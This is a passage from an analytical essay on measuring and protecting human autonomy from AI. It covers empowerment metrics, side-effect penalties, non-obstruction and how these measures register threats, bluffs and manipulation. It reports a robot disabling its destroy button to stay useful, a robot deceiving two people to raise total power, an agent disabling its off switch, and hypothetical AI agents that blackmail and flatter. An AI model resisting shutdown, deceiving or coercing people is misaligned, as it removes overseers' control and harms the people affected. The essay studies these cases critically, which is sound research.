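Taking a new option can also eliminate all the others. In the 2025 paper, the robot can give somebody a pill that would put her in a permanent coma, leaving her with only the goal of staying alive. If she can otherwise attain 100 goals and the robot's discount is 0.99, it gives her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. The robot therefore gives the pill almost exclusively to people who won't use it, regardless of whether they would take it by mistake or after long reflection. The 2026 paper predicts that the robot would be even more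 reluctant to supply the means to harm somebody else, because that would also make power less equal.

Off switches involve a similar trade-off, but here the robot also counts its own usefulness to the person. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and the person values having both. In the 2026 paper's numerical example, she can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. (The paper describes these figures as bits but uses them in its arithmetic as numbers of goals.) The robot enables the pause button if it expects her to keep the robot paused less than about one-eleventh of the time. It disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it, because a destroyed robot, unlike a paused one, can't help her again later.

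These results depend on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness. By the same formula, a robot that believed it had doubled the number of goals she could attain from 50 to 100 would disable the pause button if it expected her to use the button more than about 1% of the time. A robot that overestimates its usefulness is therefore harder to stop, which is a problem because people most need to stop robots that are mistaken. In one of the 2025 calculations, the robot left both buttons working if the chance of her destroying the robot was 0.1% per step and she could still attain at least 92 of her 100 goals without it. Even if the mathematics is right, it doesn't settle whether people should accept a machine that protects itself on these grounds.

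### Hoarded switches and useful lies

A robot with this objective can gain power without seeking it. The 2025 paper describes a row of closed boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a person can read, and only the robot can read the rest. Suppose each box holds ten switches and the person can read four of the labels. The robot opens a box, hands over those four and moves on, because handing over the other six would take time and give her nothing she could use. After five boxes she has 20 switches and the robot has 30. The robot has no reason to operate its 30, but if the next box opens only after somebody has flipped all the leftover switches, the robot will flip them.

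If some switches could destroy the world, the robot would eventually stop opening boxes, because its policy sometimes picks bad actions. A more erratic robot would stop sooner, but would also be more likely to open another box by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it were error-prone, then act more carefully than planned. They also propose making it assume a small chance that it will break down or start minimising human power, which should discourage plans that make people depend on it. They are less sure that the hoarding itself is a problem, because the person's power grows too.

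The other unwelcome result concerns honesty. The robot gains nothing by lying to someone about a broken lever, but a false belief can also change what people do to each other. In a 2025 example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each has one goal. A person's chance of reaching her goal is:

| Her choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 75% | 33% |
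| Defect | 100% | 17% |

Each person does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. When both have accurate beliefs about each other, one defects and has a 100% chance, while the other cooperates and has a 33% chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this makes P about −3.3. Now suppose the robot deceives both people into believing that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, each has a 75% chance, and P rises by 1.5 bits to about −1.8.

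One of them is better off as a result, but the other has lost a quarter of her chance of success. Heitzig and Potham remark that the better total might justify the manipulation, and in 2026 they still leave open whether it is undesirable. As a possible remedy, they suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, but neither paper tests it. The designers would have to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from manipulation.

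### A key, a door and the problem of scale

The only experiment is in the 2025 paper. In a small grid, a simulated person wants to reach a green square, but a locked door she can't open is in the way. The robot doesn't know her goal, and its list of possible goals includes every open square. It first learns how she would try to reach each square, then learns its own policy by trial and error, using a table with an estimated score for each combination of state and action. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

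Nobody programmed those steps. The last one is encouraging because a robot standing in the doorway would have kept her from most of the squares she had just gained. But the experiment leaves most of the theory untested. There was only one person, so the robot never had to divide power between people, and there was no coercive agent or anyone else who wanted to keep her locked in. The training also included temporary bonuses for exploring, which may have helped the robot find the key. Heitzig and Potham didn't compare their robot with one that maximised empowerment, which would also have had a reason to unlock the door, since doing so gave her more squares to reach.

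The 2026 paper adds no experiments. It announces a companion paper on estimating the metrics at scale and testing them, which does not seem to have come out yet. The exact method works backwards from every possible ending and calculates C for every person, goal and state on the way. An office described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. Sampling goals instead of adding them all up would help, and the 2025 paper sketches a version that replaces the tables with neural networks. Heitzig and Potham expected the first stage, learning how people behave, to work reliably. They were less confident about the second, because the robot learns from a score of what people can attain, and its own policy affects that score.

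Even the model of human behaviour can be ambiguous when situations repeat. For one simulated person with two actions, the 2025 equations have three solutions, in which she takes the better action about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. Each solution is self-fulfilling because, if she expects to choose badly later, she gains less from choosing well now and so does it less often. A robot would have to choose one of these solutions before it could calculate her power.

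*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that calculations of power, however fast, require a model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. A household robot whose model left out the stairs would calculate that a wheelchair user could reach every room in the house. In realistic settings, there is also no correct world model to compare the robot's with. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading the robot to overestimate how capable people are.

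Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a partial check that uses records of what happened to compare how often people achieve a goal they pursue with how often it would happen by chance alone. This comparison might show that a robot had overestimated people's power, if someone had recorded what those people were trying to do.

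## Should autonomy be a goal or a limit?

Heitzig and Potham make human power the only thing their robot tries to increase. Most AI systems have some other job, such as writing code or managing a calendar. Their designers can instead protect people's autonomy by lowering the system's score whenever somebody loses autonomy, or by forbidding actions that reduce autonomy, whatever the system would gain from them.

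Any of the three designs could have stopped the blackmailing agent. If its only goal had been the employee's freedom, it would have had no use for the password. A limit against threats would have stopped it. So would a penalty of more than 7.5 points, because the threat's expected score was 7.5 points higher than the polite request's. The designs differ more in what they would make the scheduling assistant do.

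### Why following intent may not be enough

Many safety researchers want AI that does what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this won't protect people, because an AI can change what they intend. An intent-following AI picks the action it expects people to rate most highly, but people can't judge actions that are too complex or unfamiliar, and they can feel in control when they aren't. A few predictable wishes are also easier to satisfy than many changing ones, so an AI that depends on people's approval has a reason to simplify their wishes, and they may never notice.

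In the main simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four options that give equal rewards in the long run. When the value she places on each option drifts at random, she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to her. This increase is 1/200 the size of the random drift, but by the end of 10,000 steps she chooses the same option almost every time. Giving the AI a fixed record of her original values slows this narrowing but doesn't prevent it.

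This is good evidence that small nudges can add up, but weaker evidence that an AI would learn to simplify people. The researchers assumed that recommendations change what she values, and the AI never plans to exploit this. The other three options also remain available, but she has stopped wanting them, which is a loss of authenticity rather than of freedom of choice. Her total reward even rises, which supports the main argument that the change would count as a success under a score based on her current wishes.

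An AI that really understood people might learn that they want to stay in control. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the AI would at best learn an approximation, and could trade it away against easier aims. They therefore want the AI to evaluate agency separately. In simplified notation, it would choose the action that maximises:

Approval + m₁f(g₁) + m₂f(g₂) + … + mₙf(gₙ)

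Each g is a goal that some affected person might pursue, and f(g) combines how much the goal contributes to her well-being with her ability to achieve it after the action. The multiplier m is 1 if the action does not lower f(g), and some other number if it does.

Mitelut and colleagues don't explain how to calculate f or what m should be after a loss. They count only goals that promote well-being, so somebody has to decide which goals do. They also leave open how far ahead to look and how many people to include. They accept that an exact calculation may be impossible, and suggest starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

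The formula also has a flaw that a better choice of m wouldn't fix. Suppose the employee has two goals worth 5 points each, and an action reduces one of them to 3. If m is 0.5 after a loss, the agency term is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. To protect her more strongly, a designer might set m to −10, which makes the term 5 − 30 = −25. But if the action destroys the goal, f is 0, so the term is 5 whatever m is. Destroying a goal would then score higher than damaging it. Multiplying m by the amount lost, instead of the amount left, would solve this.

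Nobody has tested the formula in the simulation. To preserve the person's choices, the researchers instead put a hard limit on how far the AI could lower the value of any option, and they call the result trivial. The formula is also partly a goal, because the AI gains points by raising f. So the scheduling assistant would have some reason to stop the blackmailer, if its list included the goal of keeping both the password and the secret.

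### Penalties from the AI's own point of view

Older penalties address a different problem, which is side effects. A robot that earns points only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty meant to discourage such damage without listing every fragile object. The penalty still lets a robot break eggs to make an omelette if the omelette is worth enough, whereas a ban on irreversible actions would be too strict to allow it.

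Their measure, relative reachability, compares the states the robot can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as having done nothing. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability across all states, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. If there are ten states, and breaking the vase puts five permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.5 times that weight. Breaking more vases increases the penalty. Under a simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

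Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with a set of extra goals, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, estimates how well the AI could pursue each extra goal after an action and after doing nothing:

Score = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable scores ÷ total attainable score after doing nothing)

Suppose the AI could score 4, 5 and 1 on three extra goals after doing nothing, and 4, 2 and 3 after some action. The changes are 0, 3 and 2, which add up to 5, or half the original total of 10. Multiplying that half by λ = 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.34 points for the action.

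The method penalises gains as well as losses to deter the AI from avoiding being switched off. If the AI expects someone to switch it off, hiding in the factory improves its prospects of achieving nearly every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter it from hiding. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still uses the method, adds that penalising any change also discourages the AI from preserving particular abilities for itself.

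In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals prevented most of the side effects. This suggests that many goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few protects others. But the version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, before the shutdown took effect. In the paper's worked example, which uses the discount from the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 point when it should be 250. Simulating several steps of inaction solves this. If λ was above 1, the AI never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and removed every other option. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that the method also scales to complex environments.

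*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticises both methods for measuring what the AI can do. An AI that locks the employee out of her account can let her back in at any time, so it loses almost none of its own abilities. Attainable utility preservation might deter the blackmailer, but mainly because the administrator password would increase the blackmailer's abilities. If it wanted her to withdraw a complaint instead, its abilities might hardly change. Relative reachability would penalise publishing the emails, since nobody can make her colleagues forget them, but it would not penalise an empty threat to publish them.

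Applying a penalty to the person's empowerment instead of the AI's would bring back a problem that Krakovna and colleagues describe. Empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another, so an agent could replace the employee's privacy with a new option without penalty. Comparing each goal separately would show the loss.

### What an AI must not do

Turner later proposed a standard for AI called non-obstruction, which treats goals separately. Switching the AI on must not leave a person worse at pursuing any goal in a given set:

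V(g, AI on) ≥ V(g, AI off), for every goal g in the set

V is how well she would do if she tried to achieve g, given her actual abilities. Suppose that with the scheduling assistant off, the employee has a 90% chance of finishing a report on time and a 50% chance of getting a promotion. With it on, the chances are 89% and 80%. The assistant fails the test because a large gain on one goal doesn't make up for a small loss on another. It would pass if the test allowed it to reduce her chances of achieving any goal by up to 2%. The set can also leave out goals such as blackmailing people, so that a protective AI can obstruct them.

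Turner meant non-obstruction to explain why people want AI systems that accept correction. He did not mean it as a rule to program, since nobody can calculate how a person would pursue every goal she might have. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made non-obstruction precise and proved that it is equivalent to obedience combined with vigilance, as long as changes in the person's preferences and behaviour don't make her less vigilant. Roughly, obedience means that the AI shuts down when she tells it to, and vigilance means that she tells it to when she needs to. A stricter standard, shutdown instructability, also requires caution, and they show that it preserves human autonomy. But these results concern an AI and the person who can give it instructions, so they don't cover the blackmailing agent, which doesn't take orders from the employee.

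Another kind of limit protects a person's boundaries. In a series of forum posts in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a boundary, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, as whatever separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings and controls what passes between them. He modelled a violation as influence or information that crosses without going through the boundary's own channels. David Dalrymple, who researches AI with mathematical safety guarantees, suggested using boundaries to specify what an AI must not do. He conjectured that a list of such limits could be enough to prevent the worst catastrophes, and that an AI could respect all of them.

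A boundary rule would forbid the blackmailing agent to read the employee's private mail or copy the password off her laptop. The threat itself is harder to forbid because it arrives in her inbox, which exists to receive messages from other people. She reads it and decides what to do, so nothing has bypassed her. The rule would have to cover threats to cross a boundary as well as actual crossings. Even then, it would still miss a threat to do something that crosses no boundary, such as getting her transferred to a worse job.

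Developers' published rules also consist mostly of limits. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It bars businesses that deploy Claude from using it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through threats or false urgency. A few rules are absolute, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These restrict only what Claude does, and Claude can always satisfy them by refusing to act. Respect for users' autonomy is not an absolute rule, so Claude has to weigh it against other considerations. The constitution also distinguishes not causing harm from intervening unasked to prevent it, and discourages such intervention in many cases.

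The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly states that the company will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It also forbids the models to enforce law or morality, for instance through whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model that followed either document would refuse to write the blackmail message. If the scheduling assistant used such a model, it could warn the employee and, if she asked, help her report the threat. It would presumably not attack the other agent on its own initiative.

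### Standing by or stepping in

A limit on the assistant's own acts allows it to stand by while another agent blackmails the employee. The advantage of such a limit is that no attacker can force the assistant to break it.

Autonomy could instead be a limit on the result. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests that a robot could pursue some other aim while ensuring that total human power never falls over time, or never falls below its starting level. It warns that this might be impossible. Suppose the employee's freedom is worth 10 points before the threat and 6 afterwards, and the blackmailer runs on a server that the assistant can't reach. The assistant can raise her score to 8 by warning the security team. A rule that requires 10 forbids every option, including doing nothing, so it gives the assistant no reason to choose the warning.

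The designers could tell the assistant to get her score as close to 10 as it can, but once an attacker has acted, that instruction is a goal instead of a limit. They could instead require only that her score never falls from one moment to the next. The assistant would then have to prevent the threat, but if it failed, 6 would become the new minimum and the rule would no longer require it to help her.

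Making freedom the goal gives the assistant a reason to help at any stage, but it allows trade-offs between people. Suppose the blackmailing agent does useful work for 50 other employees, adding 0.1 points to the freedom of each, and the assistant can stop the threat only by shutting the agent down. Those employees would lose 5 points in total, and the employee being blackmailed would gain 4. An assistant that maximised the sum would leave the agent running. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with less power, but they still allow some such trades. A penalty also allows such trades unless it is so large that no gain can outweigh it, in which case it works like a limit.

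A goal also gives an AI reason to act on mistaken judgements. The models that defied the founder in Lynch and colleagues' simulation were right about the fraud, but a model that misread an ordinary payment could have acted the same way. This is a reasonable argument for the developers' limits, at least while AI systems make such mistakes. But an AI that has only limits protects people from its own actions, not from those of other AI systems or people.

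Combining the two seems more promising. The AI would have a goal of restoring freedom that others have taken away, and limits on how it may do so. It could warn the employee, preserve evidence and alert the security team, but it could not read unrelated mail or threaten the agent's owner. This would sometimes leave her without help, for example if the security team ignored the warning. The designers would accept this so that the AI didn't become another source of coercion.

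### Compared with what?

Every penalty and most limits need a baseline, which matters as much here as in Nozick's account of threats. Suppose again that the employee's freedom is worth 10 points before the threat and 6 after it, and that the assistant can restore it to 10 by stopping the blackmailer.

| Baseline for the employee's freedom | Points | Assistant does nothing | Assistant stops the blackmailer |
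|---|---|---|---|
| This morning, before the threat | 10 | Loss of 4 | No loss |
| What happens if the assistant does nothing | 6 | No loss | Gain of 4 |
| The same day without the threat | 10 | Loss of 4 | No loss |

If the baseline is inaction, the assistant has no duty to help. If the penalty also counts gains, as in attainable utility preservation, the assistant loses 4 points for rescuing her. Non-obstruction has a related weakness, because its baseline is a world with the AI off. If the blackmailer is certain to publish the emails at five o'clock, the assistant could publish them itself at that moment and leave her no worse off than if it had been off.

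Comparing with this morning gives the right answer about the threat, but it also counts losses that nobody should prevent. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish was irreversible, so robots that used relative reachability or attainable utility to compare the present with the starting state took it off the belt. Similarly, if the employee accepts a transfer at noon that closes off options worth 3 points, the assistant would count a loss of 7 points instead of 4, and would have a reason to block the transfer as well as the blackmail.

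A past baseline also depends on when it starts. In the case of the emails published every Friday, a baseline from last week already includes the abuse.

Inaction can mean doing nothing from the start or doing nothing at the latest step. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with the first definition using a robot that earns points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have fallen and broken, so after collecting its points, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A protective AI with this penalty might likewise stop the blackmailer and later release the emails itself. Comparing only the latest action with doing nothing removes that incentive, and this version did well in all three main test environments.

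The penalty still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty doesn't count smaller harms such as spilling the coffee. Similarly, if doing nothing means letting every threat through, a system that filters a company's mail for threats can mishandle one and still compare well with doing nothing.

The best baseline for the employee is the same day without the threat. It includes her transfer, so the assistant counts only the 4 points she lost to the blackmail. But the assistant can't use this baseline to measure the harm done by coercive messages until it knows which messages are coercive. Removing the agent from the imagined day altogether would also remove the useful work it does for everyone else, and removing every message that attaches a bad consequence to a refusal would also remove her manager's warning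 that she will lose a project if she misses the deadline.

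## Do the measures register threats and manipulation?

The human power metric counts the goals that the employee can reliably reach, so blackmail should lower her score even if no one classifies the message as a threat. Whether her score does fall depends on which goals are on the list. The calculations below for the password case are illustrations, not results from Heitzig and Potham's papers.

### What the threat removes

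By six o'clock, the employee will have either kept the password or given it away, and her secret will be either safe or exposed. This example ignores discounting and assumes that she makes no mistakes and could tell her colleagues about the illness herself. Before the threat, she can bring about any of the four combinations, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. After it, she can no longer keep both the password and her secret. That leaves three combinations, so her power falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

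Other lists give other answers:

| Goals on the list | Bits before the threat | Bits after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the password; give it away | 1 | 1 |
| Those two, plus secret safe; secret exposed | 2 | 2 |
| The four combinations | 2 | 1.58 |
| The four single goals and the four combinations | 3 | 2.81 |
| The four combinations, if she can't publish the secret herself | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows don't register the threat, because she can still achieve each goal on its own. The last row is more worrying, because the fall from 2 bits to 1.58 depends on her being able to publish the secret herself. If she can't, she starts with two combinations (keep the password with the secret safe, or give it away with the secret safe). The threat replaces the first with a worse one, as Pettit says penalties do, but a plain count still gives two. Similarly, if the agent threatened to publish a colleague's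 emails, which she has never seen, her score wouldn't change.

The measure can register the threat if it looks further ahead. Suppose eight jobs are open to her next year if the secret is safe, but only four if it gets out, and each goal combines a job with keeping or losing the password. She then has 16 combinations before the threat and 12 after it, so her power falls from 4 bits to 3.58 even if she can't publish anything. If exposure would leave her only one job, her power falls to 3.17 bits. If the agent instead copies the password off her laptop, she loses all eight combinations in which she keeps it, which leaves her with 3 bits.

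The goals also need dates. At noon the employee still has both her password and her secret, so an undated goal of keeping both would count as attained until the emails went out at five. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper avoids this by suggesting goals that refer to a particular time or to the final outcome.

### The philosophers' version

Some political philosophers had already argued that threats remove combinations. They start from a strict view on which a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else has made it impossible. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, gives the example of someone facing a neighbour's garden wall. He is unfree to enter the garden if the wall is three metres high and he can't climb it, but free to enter if it is two metres high and he could get over with a huge effort. By this standard the employee is free to keep the password, because nobody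 has made it impossible for her to do so.

Hillel Steiner accepts that result and denies that threats reduce liberty at all. He argues that threats and offers both work by changing which option a person prefers. In Carter's example, an offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will usually influence a driver far more than a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine took away her freedom to park there, the more powerful offer would too, and few people believe that the offer does.

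Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, credits the reply to J. P. Day, Carter and Matthew Kramer. Carter agrees with Steiner about each single action but argues that a person's overall freedom depends on which sets of actions she can perform together. Someone who can do any one of three things, but no two together, is less free than someone who can do all three. The victim of "your money or your life" can still keep her money or walk away, but she can't do both. Physically preventing an action removes every set that contains it, whereas a threat removes only some of those sets.

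This also answers Steiner's point about offers. The fine removes the combination of parking and keeping the $10, whereas the offer only adds the combination of leaving the space empty and being $10,000 richer.

This measure of power doesn't settle the dispute about baselines, though. In the Friday emails case, the employee expects exposure whatever she does, so she has two combinations, and her power is 1 bit. When the agent offers to skip a week in return for the password, she gains a third combination, and her power rises to 1.58 bits. An alarm triggered by a fall in power would not go off. An AI trying to raise her power would do better, because it compares its available actions, and stopping the agent altogether would give her 2 bits.

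Carter's measure also accounts for uncertainty, since it weights each set of actions by how likely somebody is to prevent it. The metric does something similar. If there is a 50% chance that the agent would really publish the secret, she has a 50% chance of keeping both the password and the secret. With ζ = 2, that combination counts as a quarter of a goal, so her power is log₂ 3.25, or 1.70 bits.

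On Carter's account, the loss begins when the agent firmly resolves to punish a refusal, even if it hasn't yet told her. The metric also registers the loss at that point, provided the world model predicts the agent correctly. A protective AI that sees only her inbox would not learn of the agent's resolve until the threat arrived there.

### The combination she wanted most

The metric is neutral between goals, so it falls by the same amount whether the employee loses "password kept, secret safe" or "password given away, secret exposed", which she would never choose. An AI could bring her back to 2 bits by giving her any new combination, such as keeping the password and announcing her illness on a podcast.

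The blackmailer picked this combination because the employee cares about it now, and a measure that ignores this will always understate what a well-chosen threat takes away. The case for neutrality is that, as Carter argues, freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people can't predict what they will want. The employee, for example, may decide next year to speak publicly about her illness.

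*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a middle way, in which the AI forms beliefs about which goals a person has and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by those beliefs. Suppose the AI is 85% sure that she wants to keep both the password and the secret, and gives each of the other combinations 5%. Multiplying the average by four, to keep the scale the same, gives:

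- Before the threat: log₂(4 × 1) = 2 bits
- After the threat: log₂(4 × 0.15) ≈ −0.74 bits

The loss is now 2.74 bits instead of 0.42, which seems closer to how she would see it.

The AI may get the 85% wrong if it infers her goals from her behaviour. It will see her send the password at 4:55 and may conclude that she wanted to. If it then moves the 85% to "password given away, secret safe", her score after the threat rises to log₂(4 × 0.95), or 1.93 bits, and the measure barely registers the blackmail. To avoid this, the AI would have to know already that she acted under threat, which is what the measure was meant to detect. It could ask her, but a blackmailer can tell her what to answer. It could also rely on the goals she had before the message came, if it had known her long enough and those goals hadn't changed for other reasons.

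### Bluffs and lies

Suppose the agent has no copy of the emails. Nothing would happen if she refused, so on Carter's measure she has lost no freedom to act. He accepts such exceptions but thinks they matter little in politics, because a government that never carried out its threats would soon lose its power to make people obey. He also thinks governments rarely threaten third parties, because doing so causes resentment. But a blackmailer may need to succeed only once and has no reason to care about resentment, so neither point is reassuring in that case. An AI agent could send the same bluff to thousands of people and profit if a few believed it.

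Garnett uses a more extreme case to argue that the theory is incomplete. A has implanted a chip in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B obey every whim. After five years the chip fails without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. If freedom is only the absence of prevention, B became free when the chip failed. Garnett finds this implausible, because B is as much under A's control as before. He concludes that negative freedom consists of both not being prevented from acting and not being coerced when one does act.

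The human power metric falls between these positions because it depends on what a person would do to pursue each goal. Suppose the employee believes the bluff but would still publish the secret herself if she wanted it known. If she wanted to keep both the password and the secret, she would believe she couldn't. If she refused anyway, she would succeed, and her power would still be 2 bits. If she gave in, it would be 1.58 bits, and if she were equally likely to do either, it would be 1.70. Empowerment keeps its original value in all three cases because it assumes that she uses her options as well as possible.

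The same difference appears in an example of Kramer's that Garnett quotes, in which a kidnapper forgets to lock a shed and his prisoner never tries the door because she is certain it is locked. Kramer says she is free to leave. If the world model predicts that she won't try the door, the metric assigns her no chance of reaching any goal outside the shed. The metric's result is more useful for a protective AI because it gives the AI a reason to tell her that the door is unlocked.

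But the metric doesn't register whether somebody else controls the employee, which is what Garnett cares about. If she gave in because of an office rumour that refusing to share passwords leads to leaks, she would lose exactly as many bits as she does to the bluff, though only the bluff puts her under somebody's control. The AI would have the same reason to correct both mistakes, which may be enough to help her, but it couldn't tell from the score alone that there was an agent to stop.

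Deception that hides the choice can remove more bits than a threat. If she would always fall for the forged message from the IT department, she would lose the password even when she was trying to keep it. Two of the four combinations would be out of reach, leaving her with 1 bit. If she would spot the forgery half the time, she would have log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. These figures assume an accurate model of how gullible she is. An AI that wrongly assumed she would always spot the forgery would record no loss.

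### Changing what she wants

Now suppose the agent flatters her for a month until she is happy to share the password. She could still keep it to herself if she wanted to. The metric measures her chance of reaching each goal if she has that goal, so it stays at 2 bits. It would fall only if the flattery also made her worse at pursuing her goals, for example by keeping her up until she was too tired to think clearly.

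Theories of negative freedom have the same problem. Garnett imagines a chip in B's brain that lets A strengthen or weaken B's desires. B was 99% likely to choose x, and the chip makes B 99% likely to choose y. Kramer and Carter say that such control can reduce freedom, and Kramer argues that it does so by closing off the other choices. Garnett replies that a desire doesn't prevent anything. Somebody who prefers apples can still take an orange, and a very virtuous person is still free to behave badly. Counting only desires that come from other people doesn't help, because an honest argument that changed B's mind would then also count as preventing B from choosing otherwise. Garnett objects to the chip because it subjects B to another's will, though he admits that this is tricky to define.

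His argument applies fully to a formula that deliberately leaves out people's actual desires. In Prunkl's terms, the metric measures agency but not authenticity. It also can't detect what she describes as adaptive preference formation, where people come to want whatever is available. After a year of Friday emails, the employee might stop caring about privacy, but her score would be the same as if she still cared.

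This has one advantage, because an AI that can't raise its score by changing people's desires has no direct reason to try. The weighted version does give it a direct reason. While the blackmail continues, the employee's weighted score is −0.74 bits, and talking her into preferring "password given away, secret safe" would raise it to 1.93 bits. Persuading her might be much easier than stopping the blackmailer.

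Other researchers have tried to define this kind of influence directly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues describe four criteria that definitions of manipulation tend to use: whether the system has an incentive to change a person, whether it acts intentionally, whether the influence is covert, and whether it harms the person. Their own definition uses the first three, so a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition can be applied without deciding whether software has intentions. Secretly steering the employee towards a better diet would also count, since the definition doesn't require harm.

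The flattering agent fits this definition. It gains from changing her, it chooses its messages for that purpose, and she doesn't know this. This would be harder to establish from outside, but one sign would be that the agent flattered only the employees who responded to flattery and changed its approach with everyone else.

A second paper by Carroll and others, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), examines whose preferences should count once an AI can change them. The month of flattery was a disaster by the employee's old values but went well by her new ones. Always using the old values would protect her from the agent, but it would also count against a friend who gave her good reasons to worry less about her colleagues' opinions. The paper compares eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and finds that each either leaves the AI with some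 reason for unwanted influence or makes it too cautious. Another definition might do better, but the result suggests that a small adjustment won't solve the problem.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that an AI should get no reward for results it achieves by changing a person, which avoids having to decide which changes are acceptable. Suppose the scheduling assistant earns a point whenever the employee accepts a meeting time. Proposing better times raises her acceptances from 50 to 60 a month, and wearing her down until she accepts anything raises them to 80. Under this method, the assistant gets credit only for what it would have achieved if her state of mind had developed without its influence. Wearing her down therefore adds nothing to its score of 60.

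This requires a causal model good enough to separate the two routes, and removing the incentive doesn't rule out the effect. If the best meeting times happened to exhaust her, the assistant would propose them anyway. The method also changes only the AI that developers train with it, so it would make a protective AI safer but wouldn't change the flattering agent.

### Power that nobody has used

A metric based on predictions also misses domination. In the earlier example, the agent has read the employee's mailbox and said nothing. If the world model predicts that the agent will never publish anything, she can reach all four combinations and has 2 bits, the same as if it had never seen her mail. Similarly, the metric counts the doors in Pettit's example as open because the doorkeeper is expected to leave them open.

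Defenders of the liberal view reply that their measures do register much of what worries republicans. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals count both actual interference and interference that would happen if a person acted in certain ways. They borrow Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to a railway, where each choice of track opens some lines and closes others. If the agent would publish the emails as soon as she complained about it, she can no longer both complain and keep her secret. A metric with complaints on its list would fall by the same 0.42 bits as it does for an open threat, although nobody has threatened her.

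The remaining case is an agent that would stay kind whatever the employee did. Carter holds that unused power reduces freedom only if there is some chance of its use. If there is a 1% chance that the agent will publish, the employee's power falls from 2 bits to 1.99. A republican would object to so small a drop, since her privacy depends on the agent's goodwill at 1% just as it does at 50%.

One possible repair is to calculate people's power by assuming the worst about what the robot and other agents will do. The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham already models people as expecting the worst from the robot when they plan. But it then calculates their power from what the robot is likely to do, so a kind and powerful robot still reduces the result very little.

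If the agent can publish the emails, the worst case is that it does. Only the two combinations with the secret exposed then remain, so her power is 1 bit. The measure now registers the domination but no longer registers the threat, because the worst case is the same whether or not the agent has threatened her.

A compromise is to assume a small chance of the worst case, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for the robot itself. With a 10% chance for the other agent, each combination that depends on its restraint has a 90% chance of success and counts as 0.81 of a goal:

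| What the agent has done | Predicted behaviour | Worst case | 10% chance of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen the emails | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Has a copy and is expected to be kind | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.86 bits |
| Has a copy and is blackmailing her | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 1.49 bits |

Only the measure in the last column ranks the three situations as most people would. It also gives a protective AI a good reason to delete the agent's copy of the emails instead of trusting the agent to behave. If the protective AI's own powers were the danger, it would have a reason to give some of them up or bind itself not to use them.

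The designers would still have to decide whom to suspect. Almost anyone could do terrible damage at their worst, as a colleague could by setting fire to the building, and if the worst case covered everybody, nobody would have much power left to measure. Pettit's account, as Garnett quotes it, could narrow the list, because it says a dominating party can interfere at will and with impunity. The colleague would go to prison, so the worst case could exclude her and still include the agent, if nobody is watching it. But the company's IT staff can also read the employee's mail, and perhaps nobody is watching them either. Giving them the same 10% as the agent would make them look equally dangerous. Giving each party its own figure would require predicting who will be kind, and the worst case was meant to replace those predictions.

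## Whose freedom counts when freedoms conflict?

Even with a perfect measure of the employee's freedom, an AI would still need a way to decide what to do when protecting her freedom reduces somebody else's. Often nobody intends the conflict, as when her assistant books the last meeting room. But if one person uses an AI to control another, the AI's designers have to decide whether that control counts as part of the first person's freedom.

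### Harm to bystanders

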